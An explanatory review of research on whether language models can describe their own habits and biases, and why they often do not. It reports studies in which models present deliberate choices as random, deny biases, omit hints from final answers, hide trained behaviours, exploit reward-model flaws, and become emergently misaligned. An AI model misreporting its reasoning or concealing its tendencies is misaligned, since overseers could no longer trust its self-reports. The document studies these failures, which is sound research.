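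In the grammar experiment, the researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

Δ = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

A value of 3 means the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first sentence as the second. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies.

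Models' replies and probabilities never correlated above 0.25, even within one model. A model's replies fit its own probabilities no better than they fit those of its twin, its base or instruction-tuned counterpart, or other models in its family. The fit was significantly worse only with unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower.

Using near-identical models makes the test fair but less sensitive, since their probabilities may be too similar for any self-advantage to show. The researchers therefore also measured how similar each pair of models was and looked for a self-advantage beyond what similarity predicted. They found none in either this experiment or a second one that used nonsense text to make the models disagree more. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

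Later results are mixed too. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families did. Some of that advantage may come from models seeing their own reasoning text, though Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had an advantage.

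Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own behavior across many situations matched that behavior only slightly better than they matched other models' behavior, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the models were partly describing how they had acted before the training.

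Even a clear advantage over outsiders wouldn't prove that a model monitors itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that self-simulation is ordinary prompt processing, and that the reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

### Anticipating an answer

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an undated interim report, tests self-prediction without asking the model to describe its behavior. The prompt repeats a multiple-choice question that the model answered earlier but leaves out its answer. It then states that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. A model that can predict its earlier answer should avoid that option.

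A model may also change its answer just because the prompt is different. The researchers therefore ran a second version, which told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. If *c* is the share of answers that change in the first version and *n* the share in the second, the score is

(*c* − *n*)/(1 − *n*)

For example, when *c* is 28% and *n* is 10%, the score is 20%. Several models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have. The strongest evidence came from GPT-4.1. When it changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 57% of the time on one set of questions and 71% on another, compared with the 33% expected from a random pick among the other three options. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

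The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found a case in which models' predictions were almost entirely wrong. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), he asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favorite animal, ten times each in new conversations. The answer was the octopus 37 times out of 40, and the other three answers, all from Gemini, were the dolphin. In a larger survey, *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models 113 times each. The octopus was again the most common answer, but it made up only 37% of responses.

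Schwitzgebel then started 12 new conversations by asking for the models' second-favorite animal. They named the octopus in 11. When he then asked for their favorite, they mostly chose crows or ravens. In 10 of these conversations, he asked whether the model would have named the octopus if he had asked for its favorite first. Every answer was no or probably not. He also asked how often they would name the octopus as their favorite. ChatGPT and Grok answered 0% or close to it, Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini answered 0% once and 30% once.

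By the time Schwitzgebel asked for the percentage, each model had already ranked the octopus second, so answering that the octopus usually comes first would have contradicted that ranking. The errors may therefore reflect pressure to stay consistent as well as a lack of self-knowledge. Asking for the percentage at the start of a new conversation would help separate these explanations, but Schwitzgebel doesn't report doing so.

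He also considers the objection that "you" might refer only to the current conversation, in which the model does prefer crows. In that case, an accurate model could have answered that a different conversation would have produced a different favorite, but no model did.

### What the reported tendencies have in common

The tendencies that models reported best, taking risks and writing insecure code, have ordinary names and are evident from the content of each training example. A reader can recognize the risky choice or find the flaw in the code from one example. The habits in earlier sections, however, usually aren't visible in any single answer.

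But training also repeated each of these behaviors in example after example, which could itself make them easier to report. None of these studies ran a fairer comparison, which would fine-tune a model just as consistently to pick the first of two answers and then ask it about that habit.

Two results go beyond this pattern. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, models described how much weight they gave to attributes such as ceiling height, although these weights show only across many choices. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models learned to predict the second character of their own answers, which has nothing to do with the answers' meaning. Llama, trained only on its most likely answers, also gave fairly accurate probabilities for the alternatives on one task. Its average error was 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama's answers.

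Models still don't report some other tendencies that fit the pattern. For example, "octopus" is an ordinary word and appears in almost every answer about favorite animals. In the leisure experiment described earlier, models stated their activity preferences but denied acting on them.

The clearest exceptions come from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' harmfulness averaged 0.71 and their own ratings of it averaged 0.62, even though the trivia answers they were trained on didn't directly show harmful behavior. After retraining on correct answers, the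 self-ratings fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the models trained on legal and security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on more than 90% of test questions. Bad legal advice is as easy to name and recognize as bad medical advice, so ease of recognition can't explain why the models described themselves differently.

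Steering can also change a model's self-description or its behavior with little effect on the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used steering vectors on four small open models as they answered personality questionnaires and played two gambling games. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-takers or broad personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change how the models played in any. Vectors made from the models' own choices in a game changed how they played in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire answers.

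The choice-based vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may have captured something specific to one game, such as turning over more cards, rather than a general taste for risk that a questionnaire could detect. When the researchers combined the two kinds of vector in opposite directions, they could make a model report one attitude to risk and act on the other in 69% to 89% of the combinations they tried.

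## Why these habits are missing from models' descriptions of themselves

Nobody seems to have asked models about four of the seven habits covered so far and checked their answers. The table shows where each habit came from and what models have reported about it.

| Habit | Where it entered training | Can one answer show it? | Do ordinary words name it? | What models say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
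| Favoring a position | Design and training both contribute; post-training can reverse the favored position | No | Yes: "the first option" | Judges' reasons leave out order; no known test of direct questions |
| Favorite numbers and non-random picks | Mostly post-training | Rarely | Yes: "7" | Often present the choice as random, sometimes with a general caveat |
| Overused words and patterns | Probably post-training | Only if they recur within it | Yes: "underscore" | No known test |
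| Goblins | A reward in reinforcement learning, probably strengthened by fine-tuning examples | It can show the word but not how often it recurs | Yes: "goblin" | No known test |
| Recurring names and plots | Probably post-training; exact source unknown | No | Yes: "Elias" | No known test |
| Stereotyped word pairings | Probably pretraining, with post-training changing direct answers more | Often, because one answer contains many pairings | Yes: "men and careers" | Reject stereotypes when asked; ChatGPT admitted the pattern when asked how it could be wrong |
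| Biases in hiring, loans and admissions | Possibly post-training; no direct test | No | Yes: "race" or "formal tone" | Rarely cite the factor; Grok sometimes calls it irrelevant |

Post-training probably affects most of these habits, but it also produced the risk-taking that models could describe. The stage of training therefore can't explain the missing reports by itself. There are five other possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

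- Models learn to describe themselves from text about AI and from training on how an assistant should talk.
- The habit exists only across many answers, while a model sees one conversation.
- The habit works below the level of concepts that words can name.
- The model aims to be unbiased but can't detect that it has failed.
- Training penalized admissions of bias.

### Descriptions learned from other text

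If models learn to describe themselves from text about AI, their self-descriptions should fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them. Blandfort and Pawar found this pattern. Even when models saw the exact test questions, a model's own predictions fit its behavior less well (0.24) than the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that pretraining supplies a general picture of AI assistants, and that neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

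Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. On six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of misuse under pressure, models consistently denied misuse when asked about themselves, but gave higher estimates for some situations than for others when asked about AI agents in general.

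### A questionnaire checked against human raters

Models' questionnaire answers might not match their behavior because psychologists designed the questionnaires for people. Contreras tested this in June 2026 with 300 items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

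Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14, which noisy ratings can't easily explain. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

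Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, though with only 25 models this could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity was also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The LLM judges' ratings matched some self-reports more closely than human ratings did. Self-reports of responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Agreement between the judges and people was 0.59.

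These three figures are hard to reconcile if all three measures reflect a single quality. Suppose that quality correlates with self-reports at *a*, with judges' ratings at *b* and with human ratings at *c*, all positive. The correlations between the measures would then be *ab*, *bc* and *ac*. Because *b* can't exceed 1,

*ac* ≥ *ab* × *bc*

Self-reports should therefore have correlated with human ratings at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, which suggests that judges and self-reports share something that human ratings lack, but the shortfall could be due to chance. Differences in length and formatting don't explain the agreement between judges and self-reports.

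Judges and self-reports may draw on the same learned idea of a good assistant. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match, but did not test this.

### The two-process theory

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training shapes self-descriptions in two ways. In "persona installation", a model learns to describe itself as warm, absorbed and interested in meaning. In "attribution gating", it learns not to claim distress, flaws or a desire for power, although it can still make such claims when answering as a simulated person.

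A 48-item questionnaire, written to test the theory, was given to 67 base models and their post-trained versions. After post-training, agreement with the warm items rose by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. Some of this rise may come from the format, because the base models could answer only with a number, while the post-trained ones answered in a chat.

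The evidence for gating comes from how differently models answer as themselves and as a person. Among 41 models, the quarter that scored lowest on the gated items averaged 0.19 on distress items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The quarter that scored highest averaged 0.54 and 0.58.

The effect of post-training on gated-item scores varied widely, and scores did not fall in general. In one Qwen model, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Base models already agreed with the distress items slightly more often when answering as a person, so post-training seems to strengthen a difference that comes from pretraining. In the OLMo models, the large changes came during fine-tuning on examples.

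The questionnaire asks about feelings and character, not statistical habits, and Plisiecki and colleagues did not compare the answers with behavior. But gating might also lead a model to deny a bias in itself that it would readily attribute to other AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar found constant denials, which fits this idea.

### Which habits learned descriptions can explain

The best explanation for why models reject stereotypes when asked is that they have learned to say that groups deserve equal treatment. They can say this even if they pair words in stereotyped ways. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which studies how far models trust information from different people, concludes that models treat certain words as sensitive rather than the category those words describe. A direct question about race could therefore produce a trained answer when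 a word-sorting task would not.

This explanation could also account for what models leave out when they explain loan decisions. People who write about lending usually justify a decision by income and debt, so a model that imitates them would cite those factors regardless of what influenced its choice. But imitation doesn't explain how models fine-tuned to take risks could describe that tendency when no training text had described it.

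An experiment could test whether a model's self-reports depend on what it reads about itself or on what it does. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model to favor the first option and two to favor the last. Within each pair, one copy would also train on documents saying that it favors the first option, and the other on documents saying that it favors the last. If the copies' self-reports matched the documents, that would support the idea that models learn to describe themselves from text. If the reports matched the behavior instead, the models must have some other source of information.

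### One conversation at a time

A single answer is better evidence of a strong habit than of a weak one. The models in Rozado's hiring study chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, so one such choice is only 1.27 times as likely from them as from a judge that ignores order. When GPT-4o chose a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, so a single 7 is 9.7 times as likely from GPT-4o as from a source that picks each number equally often. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions is so small that it shows only across many loan applications.

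Wu and colleagues make a similar point about verbal tics, which can be identified only from repeated observations across comparable contexts or within a long conversation. A model that starts each conversation without a record of the others lacks these observations.

A model produces each token in a forward pass, one run of its calculations. Blandfort and Pawar argue that fine-tuning can teach a model to report a property of a single reply because that property is present in the forward pass that produces the reply. A rate across many situations isn't present in any one pass. This could explain why Binder and colleagues could train models to predict the second character of a reply, while training on behavioral rates brought only narrow gains.

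But giving models a record of their behavior doesn't solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in other situations, the correlation between their predicted and actual rates was only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28.

Some habits also leave evidence within a single conversation. Just before GPT-4o writes 7, its calculations give that number a probability of nearly 1. In the giraffe experiment, Claude models often revised their estimates step by step within one chain of thought, moving toward the side of the threshold that would help the good cause. This drift could be noticed without a record of past conversations.

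Researchers could test this explanation by collecting 100 of a judge model's verdicts from separate conversations, putting them in one prompt with the order of the answers, and asking the judge which position it favors. If separate conversations are the main obstacle, it should now answer correctly. Giving the same prompt to another model would show whether the judge has any information about itself beyond what the prompt contains.

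### Habits below the level of words

Every habit in the table has an ordinary name, so a lack of vocabulary can't explain why models don't report them. But the process behind a habit may be hard to put into words. Attention can give early text more influence without the model representing anything like "I prefer the first option." Small differences in token probabilities could favor "underscore" over "show" in the same way.

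Position bias seems to fit this explanation best, but there is evidence against it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that models learn to use position to express indifference. A model with no preference between two options may always answer "A" when it must choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into ties, and the study found that this helped in modeling preferences. If the proposal is right, "I pick A when I don't care" is a simple description of the bias. But indifference can't fully explain position bias, because Yin, Vardi and Choudhary found that position sometimes overrides a preference.

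Results on reasoning are also ambiguous. Working through a question in words may reduce the influence of processes that don't depend on the question's content, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were nearly immune to position bias. But as described earlier, reasoning increased some models' position bias when they chose between gambles.

Biases about people seem to work at the level of concepts. Fuentes and Mueller found in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected several open models' internal representations of the user's expertise. They could detect this even when the models' answers didn't differ between groups, and changing the representation changed the answers. Expertise and race are both concepts with ordinary names. Karvonen and Marks found race represented inside models that favored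 Black candidates, but the models' explanations still left it out.

Researchers could test this explanation by training one copy of a model to pick the first option 80% of the time and another to pick whichever option mentions a color 80% of the time. Both habits would show only across many answers. If the second copy reported its habit but the first did not, the difference would more likely come from the kind of habit than from having access to only one conversation.

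### Aiming to be unbiased

Betley and colleagues discuss why a biased model might deny its bias. In the giraffe experiment, Claude often states in its reasoning that it will ignore the bet and give an honest estimate. The researchers count this as a denial, but Claude could be genuinely trying to be honest and failing without noticing. They find that failure striking because the reasoning repeatedly mentions the possible bias.

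Some results fit this explanation. In the giraffe-type tests, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were less biased at the maximum reasoning setting than at the high setting. More reasoning also came with less bias on the leisure task.

However, Betley and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the length of the reasoning. In the giraffe-type tests, models tended to stop reasoning sooner when their first estimate would help the good cause than when it would help the bad one. Longer reasoning would then be associated with less bias even if it did nothing to prevent it.

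In the leisure experiment, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were deliberately choosing an activity, then presented the choice as random. This behavior is harder to reconcile with an honest attempt at neutrality.

Betley and colleagues also consider whether the bias comes from values that models are meant to have. Developers train assistants to weigh some values against a user's instructions, for example by refusing harmful requests. A model might wrongly apply those values when asked for a neutral estimate. That could explain the bias but not the denial, since a model could openly say that it wanted to help the good cause, as Qwen3.6 often did.

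An attempt at neutrality could also explain a model that treats applicants unequally while citing only their finances. It explains little about goblins or lighthouse keepers, because a request for a story doesn't ask for neutrality. People can sometimes detect their own biases. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) found that 727 people's reports of how 11 biases had influenced them correlated with the measured influence at 0.3 to 0.45.

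A useful test would be to show Claude's reasoning about the giraffes to a new copy of the same model and ask whether the bet influenced the estimate. If the copy noticed this influence, then a model of that kind can recognize the evidence, and the original's denial would need another explanation. The researchers would also need to show the copy unbiased reasoning, to check whether it reports bias everywhere.

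### Penalties for admitting bias

Betley and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning penalized admissions of bias. If a reward model gave low scores to replies that admitted to favoring one side, the language model could learn to leave out the admission but keep the bias. It might also learn ways of reasoning that hide the bias's influence.

They found little sign that direct penalties on the chain of thought were responsible. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally let the chain of thought affect training in 7.8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for Opus 4.8 and less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were not consistently less biased or more open about their bias than Opus 4.7. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that penalties on the final replies were responsible.

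A model's final answer can omit hints that its reasoning mentions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If a model refers to a hint in its reasoning, failure to notice the hint can't explain its absence from the answer. But a keyword match doesn't prove that the model admitted using the hint. The omission also doesn't prove that training penalized admissions, because the prompt asked only for an answer.

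The rate of acknowledgment also depended on the type of hint. Young used an LLM judge to check whether the reasoning acknowledged hints that had changed the answer. The judge found acknowledgment in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer. If training had mainly penalized embarrassing admissions, the stolen answer key should have been among the least acknowledged hints. However, that hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have prompted more discussion of it.

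One hint placed the target answer first without adding any text. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison, so the study doesn't show whether models acknowledge being influenced by an answer's position.

In hiring, penalties could explain why models don't cite race or gender, since citing either as a reason to accept someone would look like discrimination. Penalties are less likely to explain why models don't mention an applicant's formal tone or proficiency in English. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it, so the biases they report mostly involve models leaving a factor out rather than falsely denying its influence.

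Researchers could test the effect of penalizing admissions of bias by starting with a model that often admits its bias, such as Qwen3.6. They would train two copies with the same rewards, penalize admissions in only one, and compare the two on unrelated tasks. If only the penalized copy began to deny its bias, that would show that penalties can produce such denials, though not that they did so in Claude.

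### Separating ignorance from silence

A model that doesn't report a habit may lack the information, or may have it but not state it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that helps distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviors, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained an adapter, a single set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behavior, and added it to fine-tuned versions of the model that they had not used to train it.

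Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviors that had also been trained not to confess to them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least some of the time. In a smaller model, a single steering vector made correct descriptions 2.4 times as frequent. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already available inside the models and that the adapter mostly helped them report it.

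The method also worked on a model trained to exploit dozens of flaws in reward models, a situation somewhat like the one that produced the goblins. With the adapter, this model described 16 of its 52 behaviors, up from two without it, but never its underlying aim of earning high reward scores.

The habits in the table may be harder to reveal, because the models have them before anyone adds an adapter. In two tests, the adapter revealed a behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when researchers had added the behavior after training the adapter. When the original model already had the behavior, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without the adapter. Adapters also produce many false reports, often of behaviors from their own training.

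Gemma-3-4b, which almost always chooses 17 from the numbers 1 to 30, would be a good model to test. Researchers could train an adapter for it on data that includes no number preferences, then ask the model for its favorite number. They would also need copies retrained to favor other numbers, to check that the adapter doesn't make every copy answer 17. If each copy named its own favorite only with the adapter, the information must already have been in the models. If none did, the models may have no usable information about the habit, which would make a penalty for admitting it a less likely explanation.
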